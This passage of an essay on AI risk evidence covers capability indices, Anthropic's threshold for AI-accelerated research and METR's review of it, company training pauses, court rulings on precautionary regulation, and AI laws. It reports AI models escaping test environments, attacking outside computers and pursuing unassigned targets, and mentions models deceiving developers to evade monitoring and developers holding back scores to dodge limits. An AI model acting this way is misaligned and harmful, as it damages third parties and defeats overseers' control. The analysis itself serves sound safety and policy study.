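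Ivanov quantified part of this objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He fitted an equation to 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (95 per cent interval 35 to 75) of the rate at which the best open models were improving. If closed models behaved the same way, a cap on loss would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov considers that far from certain, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into other methods.

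His results hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code, which makes it less likely that recent models look better only because their developers trained them on more code. But he also shows how easily a company could report a misleading figure. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z. Kaplan's objection about gaming is strongest when a high loss lets a company avoid a restriction. A company has less reason to distort the number if outsiders use it only to decide which models to examine first.

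### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index usually shows progress later than loss does, because outsiders need access to a finished model before they can run most benchmarks. It still shows progress much faster than a trial does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models that programmers used in METR's first trial, scores 142 on the index. By the time METR reported on its second trial a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 155.

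Unlike loss, the index reflected the change. Epoch AI found that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Individual scores are less exact. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162, with a 90 per cent interval from 159 to 166, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the current pace.

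A single score can also hide which abilities improved. When Epoch AI compared four measures, three showed an acceleration, mostly in programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed none. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. An acceleration in the index is therefore weak evidence about a danger such as help with biological weapons, which needs its own test.

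The time horizon and the index both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, which are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. If both accelerate together, that is weaker evidence than if two independent measures did. The index's units also depend partly on the statistical model, so a ten-point rise at the top of the scale may not mean the same gain in ability as one at the bottom.

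The cause of a jump in AI progress matters when extrapolating from it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did in late 2025. The two companies may have adopted the same method at different times. If so, someone who treated each jump as a new acceleration of the whole field would expect far too much future progress.

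Developers can raise an index by training a model on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, without improving it as much at other work. If a high score would bring restrictions, they would instead have an incentive to keep the score low, and could submit a weaker version or delay giving outsiders access.

### Asking the people who use the models

Staff at AI companies use new models before anyone outside does, so surveying them could give an earlier warning than public benchmarks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a survey in which technical staff estimated a productivity gain of about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the company did not publish the question or explain what the answer meant. Staff might have meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, including tasks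 they wouldn't have bothered to do without it.

The post asks how much faster employees would have to work without AI to be equally useful, and guesses 1.55 times. If s is that number, its rough model of the effect on AI progress is

speed of progress = (2/3) × s^0.55 + 1/3.

The last third stands for progress from larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up. With s at 4, progress would be about 75 per cent faster than without AI, and with s at 1.55 it would be about 18 per cent faster. The exponent is also uncertain, and across the range the post considers plausible, 0.3 to 0.7, a true fourfold gain would make progress 34 to 109 per cent faster. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have little to check these guesses against.

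Surveys can be wrong even when everyone answers honestly. In METR's first trial, a survey would have shown a 20 per cent saving in time, but the measurements showed a 19 per cent loss. Employees may also exaggerate because they own shares in the company or want it to slow down.

Forecasts based on trends, by contrast, have sometimes been too low. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, after METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that the prediction already felt much too conservative, even though the new estimate was very uncertain.

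Redwood Research suggests that an outside organisation should run the surveys and ask precise questions of employees who have thought carefully about them. If the organisation asked the same questions at several companies over several years, and measured how long some of the work actually took, it could learn how far off the answers usually are and in which direction.

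## What evidence has made AI companies take precautions?

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky argued for if-then commitments, which are the core of most AI companies' safety frameworks. Under such a commitment, a company must delay a model that has a dangerous capability until the matching safeguards are ready. People who doubt that the capability will ever appear can still accept the commitment, because it requires little of them unless they are wrong.

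*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR compared twelve published frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a model's release in nine, and conditions for halting its development in eight. A capability threshold sets how dangerous a model has to be before precautions apply. The company must also decide how sure it has to be that a model has reached that threshold.

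### Proof of danger, or failure to rule it out

A company can wait to act until it finds that a model is dangerous, or it can act as soon as it is unable to rule the danger out. Suppose its experts see a 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Under the first standard, the company will release the model without extra safeguards, because the burden of proof is on whoever claims that the model is dangerous. Under the second, it will add the safeguards unless someone shows that the model is safe.

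In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed this threshold. It had ruled out ASL-3 risks for every previous model, but wrote that for Opus 4 "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It also had evidence that Opus 4 knew more about such weapons than earlier models. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic tightened the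 security around the model's weights and added filters to block conversations about making weapons.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's framework has a "High" level for systems that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it classified the system as High and switched on the matching safeguards.

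In both cases the company could add the safeguards and still sell the product. The filters took work to build and probably blocked some harmless questions from biologists, but keeping a model off the market would have been a much bigger sacrifice. Acting on weak evidence made sense because the company gave up little by doing so. We can't tell from either decision whether the company would have withheld a model on the same evidence.

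Taking precautions whenever danger can't be ruled out also works badly once the tests become too easy. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged, from the trend in earlier models and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. If tests can't rule out danger in any new model, a company that follows this approach strictly must apply the safeguards to every new model. To distinguish between models, it has to pay for harder tests or rely on less conclusive evidence, as METR did.

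### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns the speed of its own research. If AI systems take over much of the work of building better AI, dangerous capabilities of every kind could arrive sooner than anyone has prepared for. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the July 2026 version of the threshold, which has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

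In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff who used the model.

In its original review in May, METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Too few people had answered the survey, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what it had learned since, including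 the results of its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Such reports would appear only after the automation had happened. METR recommended better surveys and asked Anthropic to report other indicators that would change earlier.

Anthropic published other early indicators that year. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In a recurring test, each new model tries to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 had roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. But nobody can convert these figures directly into a rate of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and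 not its quality.

In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic said it had not yet reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR read. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. It thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement could be accurate and still omit the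 doubt that readers most needed to know about, as with WHO's tweet about human-to-human transmission in January 2020.

METR staff then spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of the resulting estimates. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows how fast Anthropic's models were improving compared with their pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

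| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---:|
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, on well-specified tasks | About 2 |

METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa adds that METR's team was not unanimous. The interval in the first row is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

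Even with that interval, the choice of trigger determines when a company acts. If the interval kept the same proportions, a company that required a positive finding would wait until the estimate reached 2.5, when the whole interval would be above 2. A company that acted unless it could rule out a doubling would act once the top of the interval passed 2, at an estimate of 1.4. At an estimate of 1.9, only the second company would be taking precautions, although both had the same threshold and data. If the acceleration doubled every year (an invented rate), they would act about 11 months apart.

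People also disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed it. Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

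The disagreement may come partly from different comparisons. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the August statement as a comparison with how fast the research would go without AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress has exactly doubled, by that estimate it would be 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI would be making research only 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. Anthropic could therefore be right that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even if Cotra was right that overall progress had doubled.

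The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR used a 19-month average, but the threshold refers to the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained. If that rate was 20 per cent above the average, an estimate of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees gave a much higher number, but for their own work rather than for overall progress. They said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Under the rough model from Redwood Research described earlier, a true twelvefold gain would almost triple the speed of progress, and a gain of about five times would double it. In Cotra's model, doubling the speed of progress takes a gain of 4 to 9 times at the start. She thinks it takes something nearer 10 by now, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

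METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic intended the threshold as an early warning, so models should cross it while the risk is still low. But if the acceleration began around October 2025, the public waited 13 months for an independent estimate of it, and in the last 12 of those months Anthropic's models improved about as much as they would have in two years at the old rate.

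Outsiders still can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors go faster. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing a method for faster research could bring about the danger that METR was investigating. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. However, Anthropic removed nothing from an earlier METR review published in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it could have vetoed the entire review.

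METR's conclusion is therefore still soft evidence for most readers, although METR has less reason than Anthropic to understate the speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace. The unreleased models rule out that explanation, but only Anthropic and the people it gives access to can test them. The estimate did not surprise Mowshowitz, because company insiders had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. Others had discounted those claims. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped Cotra with her analysis, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

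### What came before the precautions of 2026

While Anthropic and METR were arguing about this threshold, companies took several costly precautions for other reasons. None of the precautions in the table appears to have been taken because of a written capability threshold.

| 2026 | Precaution | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Judgement about test results |
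| July | OpenAI pauses model training | Incident |
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning | Probably the July incident |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October | Incident |
| November | Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks | Judgement |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of a leap in its ability to hack. The decision drew wide attention, including an article by Kai Williams that Fred Talks (2026) reprinted as *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Yet Anthropic's framework set no threshold for hacking. Anterola and colleagues note that an earlier version mentioned the danger but put off choosing a threshold, and that the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic's managers therefore had to judge whether the test results justified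 restricting the model.

Independent evidence supported part of the warning two months later. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. By then Anthropic had given selected organisations time to secure their software, and on 9 June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards. If it had waited for an outside review before restricting anything, attackers would have had the model from April. The restriction was also easy to reverse, so Anthropic would have lost only a few months of sales if the jump had turned out not to be real.

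OpenAI paused training after security incidents. In 2026, AI models under test escaped their test environments several times and in some cases attacked outside computer systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called one such attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would also pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks. A September pause began after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, which directly addresses that fault.

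An incident is more persuasive than a trend because other people can check it. The companies whose systems a model attacked have their own records, so nobody needs to trust a forecast to accept that the attack happened. An incident shows that containment has already failed, but it can also be early evidence of something worse. A company that waits for incidents is relying on the first ones being mild and on somebody noticing them.

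Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used both hard evidence and a forecast when he called for slower progress in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in the attack by OpenAI's agents, a group of AI systems had pursued its goal against targets that nobody had told it to attack. The attack is hard evidence, though it did minimal damage. The forecast is Amodei's worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

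Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He says he did not support a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. This is the argument from option value, which holds that waiting is worthwhile only if someone learns something in the meantime. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

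Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. It had decided that training them required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Alignment here means how reliably a model behaves as people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

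Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports a second step, waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The wait addresses the danger that the research threshold describes. Anthropic adopted it while still saying that it had not reached that threshold, so the precaution came from the company's judgement rather than its written rule.

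### The promise to pause, and the critics

Nine months before that delay, Anthropic had removed from its policy a commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Its stated reason had little to do with the strength of the evidence. Anterola and colleagues quote its description of safety as "a collective action problem", in which the risk depends on what several developers do. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic later said it would slow down or pause only if rival laboratories verifiably did the same. Anthropic argued that one company stopping alone would only change who was in the lead.

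This is a claim about e in the formula C/(eL), where e is the share of the loss that the precaution averts. Suppose a pause by every leading company would avert half the loss, and a pause by one company would avert a twentieth. If the cost to Anthropic is the same in both cases, it should require a probability of danger ten times as high to pause alone as to pause with the others. If pausing alone would avert nothing, it would not be justified even if the danger were certain.

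However, Amodei's second essay contains an argument for a larger e. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice, job candidates say they chose the company for that reason, and other companies then adopt it too. If rivals copy caution, a company that slows down alone does more good than the collective-action argument implies. The six-week delay is a small test of whether any other company will follow.

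Some critics think the six-week delay is too short to matter. It is between 6 and 12 per cent of the year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These claims are compatible, because a delay can use up much of a company's lead and still hardly change when the industry as a whole reaches a capability. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. If so, its precautions go beyond the six-week delay.

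Some critics suspect that AI companies' warnings serve the companies themselves. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that some critics called the letter virtue signalling, or an attempt to obtain rules that would suit the companies. Others asked why people who could stop the work themselves wanted Washington to stop it. When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that the proposal was not "a genuine call to slow down", and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

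The letter's 1,100 signatures are much weaker evidence than 1,100 independent judgments would be, because many signatories work together and have seen the same internal results. A company also gives up little by making an appeal, and one that hoped to burden smaller rivals might make the same appeal. A delay is stronger evidence, because a company that did not believe in the danger would have less reason to give up six weeks of its lead.

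Anthropic's finances don't make its motive clear either. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record 11 days before it announced the delay. A cynic could point out that the investors had already paid, but the new shareholders could also lose money if Anthropic fell behind, which would give its managers a reason not to delay.

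Anthropic's treatment of its own evidence has also drawn complaints. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the company's August report for considering both the total risk from Anthropic's models and the risk they add to that from everyone else's, but objected that Anthropic concedes several criticisms in the report and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. The August report's main list of dangers also omits hacking, the danger for which Anthropic had held back a model in April.

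### Could companies share a threshold?

Each company sets its own thresholds and often tests models against them privately, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has crossed one. A company with vague criteria can release a model sooner than a stricter rival while claiming to have made similar commitments. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds with a shared way of measuring them. Companies could still set stricter ones.

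The thresholds for hacking are hard to compare. OpenAI's High level depends on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the outcome, and is met when a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. OpenAI also has a higher level, Critical, with no equivalent at the other two companies.

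Anterola and colleagues translate such thresholds into expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm per year = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. They subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. For an attack with several stages, P is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the ones before.

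Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a five-stage attack, with a 60 per cent chance of success at each stage and $200,000 of harm from each successful attack. They succeed 7.8 per cent of the time and do about $16 million of harm. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 80 per cent, they succeed 33 per cent of the time, about four times as often. If it also lets them make 1,500 attempts, the harm rises to about $98 million, roughly $83 million more than without AI.

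The formula then adjusts for how the company releases the model. If limiting access to trusted customers cuts the added harm to a tenth of what it would be with public access, the estimate falls to about $8 million. If publishing the weights triples the harm, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards, the estimate rises to about $250 million. A model with the same test result could therefore be below the threshold if its release is restricted and above it if its weights are published. Anthropic took a similar approach to Mythos Preview, without a formula.

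An auditor could check the arithmetic, but many of the inputs are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for attack volumes, success rates and the effect of each kind of release as illustrative. Even the harm from cybercrime without AI is poorly known. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, and a threshold based on reported losses would greatly understate the harm. For biological weapons, they decline to give a number because the evidence is too thin. Their method is useful there mainly for identifying what researchers would need to measure.

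One proposal for AI that speeds up AI research is to measure progress rather than estimate harm, by fitting a baseline trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. According to the proposal, a threshold of this kind already fits the wording of all three companies' policies. In many cases, the result would still depend on the choice of method. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable analyses of the same index, so the companies would have to agree on the analysis as well as the threshold before they saw the results.

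## What must a government prove before it may restrict an AI system?

A company can hold back its own model for any reason its managers accept, but a government needs a law that allows it to restrict that model, and the company can usually ask a court whether the evidence was good enough. Two American rulings, from 1976 and 1980, gave nearly opposite answers about how much evidence is enough. Both interpret particular statutes, not the Constitution, so Congress can choose either standard for AI, or a different one.

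### Lead in petrol

Refiners had been adding lead to petrol since 1923 to make engines more efficient. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered them to cut the lead content over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the agency control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm.

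Nobody could prove that lead from cars was harming people, for reasons the D.C. Circuit set out in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Lead is toxic in high concentrations, and cars produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food and old paint, and a blood test can't show where it came from. Everyone breathed polluted air, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. The harm might take a lifetime to appear, and emissions had been so high for 20 years at most.

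In December 1974, a three-judge panel struck down the EPA's rule cutting lead in gasoline. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*, the panel held that the EPA had applied the wrong standard, and that its evidence was too weak even for the standard it had used. The full court reversed the panel's decision by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that "endanger" means something less than harm, because a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it.

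The court also refused to require that harm be probable. It held that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". The threshold C/(eL) has the same property. The court also considered the burden of acting. It found it reasonable that another part of the Act required proof of an adverse effect, because a finding under that part set off a long and disruptive series of national and state measures.

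Under this D.C. Circuit ruling, an agency may rely on trends, projections from imperfect data and preliminary results, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". The court reasoned that many inconclusive studies that point the same way can add up to a good case, so it did not require a single decisive one. This reasoning is sound only if the studies don't all share the same flaw.

The manufacturers also argued that the government had to prove that lead from petrol was dangerous by itself. The court replied that hardly any source of lead could be regulated under that rule, since each adds only part of the total. An AI developer could make the same argument about a model that is only slightly more useful to criminals than its rivals' models.

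Congress endorsed the court's approach in 1977 by changing the Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. The evidence also turned out to be right. Americans' average blood lead fell by about 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead. But a comment on the ruling in the Environmental Law Reporter objected that the majority had played down how unusual such predictions were so that they would fit into ordinary judicial review.

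The ruling is less secure today because the judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of the statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, so if Congress wants an agency to act on soft evidence about AI, it should say so explicitly.

### Benzene at work

Benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980) summarises the Supreme Court's view that evidence of harm even at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best". Under its general policy for substances that cause cancer, OSHA had instead assumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set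 the limit as low as employers could manage.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, without a majority opinion. In the leading opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. OSHA could not instead require industry to prove that a level was safe.

The test is less strict than it sounds. OSHA had to show a significant risk of harm, not that harm was likely, and Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could be significant. The agency could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

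But asking whether a significant risk is more likely than not can rule out worthwhile checks or allow wasteful ones. Suppose a regulator sees a 40 per cent chance that an AI model has a flaw that would give it a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the model is otherwise harmless. The overall chance of disaster is 4 per cent, above the 2 per cent at which the $1 million checks in the earlier example became worthwhile. Under the Benzene test, the regulator could not require them, because the model probably has no flaw. If the regulator were instead 60 per cent sure of a one-in-a-thousand risk, it could be allowed to require the checks, although the chance of disaster would be only 0.06 per cent.

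OSHA restored the benzene limit of 1 part per million in 1987. By then it had estimated that a working life at 10 parts per million would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. In *Quantitative Assessment of Lives Lost Due to Delay in the Regulation of Occupational Exposure to Benzene* (1989), Nicholson and Landrigan estimated that exposures above 1 part per million between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 deaths. The Court's demand produced better evidence and was only partly responsible for the delay, since OSHA took seven years to satisfy it.

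The benzene case was still the Supreme Court's most important statement on risk regulation almost thirty years later, according to Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009). The article warns that requiring numbers may cause problems where they are hard to produce, as with the economic effects of climate change. An AI regulator would have the same problem estimating how often catastrophes will happen.

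OSHA's later treatment of cottonseed mills shows that, even under the stricter precedent, a regulator needs less proof to monitor a danger than to limit it. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, all the medical experts thought the dust in these mills was biologically active, but in 1985 OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits would reduce. The experts had recommended medical checks on the workers, partly to find out how large the risk was. OSHA required the checks, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that requirement in 1987, although OSHA had not shown a significant risk.

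### More than conjecture

European courts have their own test. In 1998 the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Nobody had proved that this happened, and the manufacturer, Pfizer, sued.

The Court of First Instance upheld the ban on 11 September 2002, in one of two judgments covered in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Under the court's test, as quoted in the case-law commentary *Precautionary Principle*, authorities do not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that a risk is real, but they may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk that rests on "mere conjecture". They must first assess how likely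 and how serious the harm would be.

This standard is close to the one for leaded petrol, but adds a formal risk assessment. An AI regulator could probably meet it with a steady rise in hacking scores and a test in which the model broke into a realistic network. A plausible story about what a later model might do would not be enough.

European judges also expect regulators to consider the drawbacks of a precaution. In 2018 the same court, by then called the General Court, upheld limits on three insecticides that may harm bees but annulled most of the limits on a fourth, fipronil, because the European Commission had not assessed the consequences of restricting it.

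### What AI laws and bills require

AI laws and proposals differ as much as these rulings do. The table shows how they stood in early December 2026. Unless Congress provides otherwise, a company can usually challenge a federal agency's order in court after the agency issues it, so the table assumes this for the three bills.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Burden of proof | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
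| EU AI Act (in force) | More than 10^25 operations in training | Company must show that its model is an exception | Company notifies the Commission within two weeks | EU courts |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 operations in training; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | State must prove a breach, but not danger | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; no power to block | State courts |
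| MONITOR Act (Senate bill) | Any planned release of an advanced model | Company must obtain approval | No release before approval | Federal courts, afterwards |
| SAFE AI Act (House draft) | Failure to meet federal standards, or a serious and immediate danger | Company for the standards, government for the emergency | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Federal courts, afterwards |
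| FRONTIER Act (House bill, revised) | Regulator considers a model dangerous | Government | After an outside evaluation | Federal courts, afterwards |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government | After a court agrees | A court, beforehand |

The EU and California both start from the amount of computing used to train a model. An auditor can check this against records, but it measures the scale of training rather than the model's danger. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above the Act's computing threshold is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model where necessary, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse.

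A compute limit is easy to apply but can miss capable models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic reported in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Those models would fall below California's limit, although Anthropic's general duties don't depend on every model exceeding it.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks in US state and European rules. SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Most of these involve actual harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, so reports will usually come only after the harm has occurred. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring,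 which the developer must report even if nobody has been hurt. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from earlier in 2026, did not require actual harm, but it left out deception.

Before SB 53 became law, California's expert advisers had argued that evidence should include more than observed harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also counts modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past cases, because the science of testing AI is immature. One of its two lead writers was Rishi Bommasani, who had argued in his earlier article for a high standard of proof only before "highly committal" measures. The California report recommends making companies disclose more and having outsiders verify what they disclose. It also advises lawmakers to make it possible to change a threshold or replace the measure it is based on. SB 53 accordingly requires the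 state's technology department to review key definitions every year.

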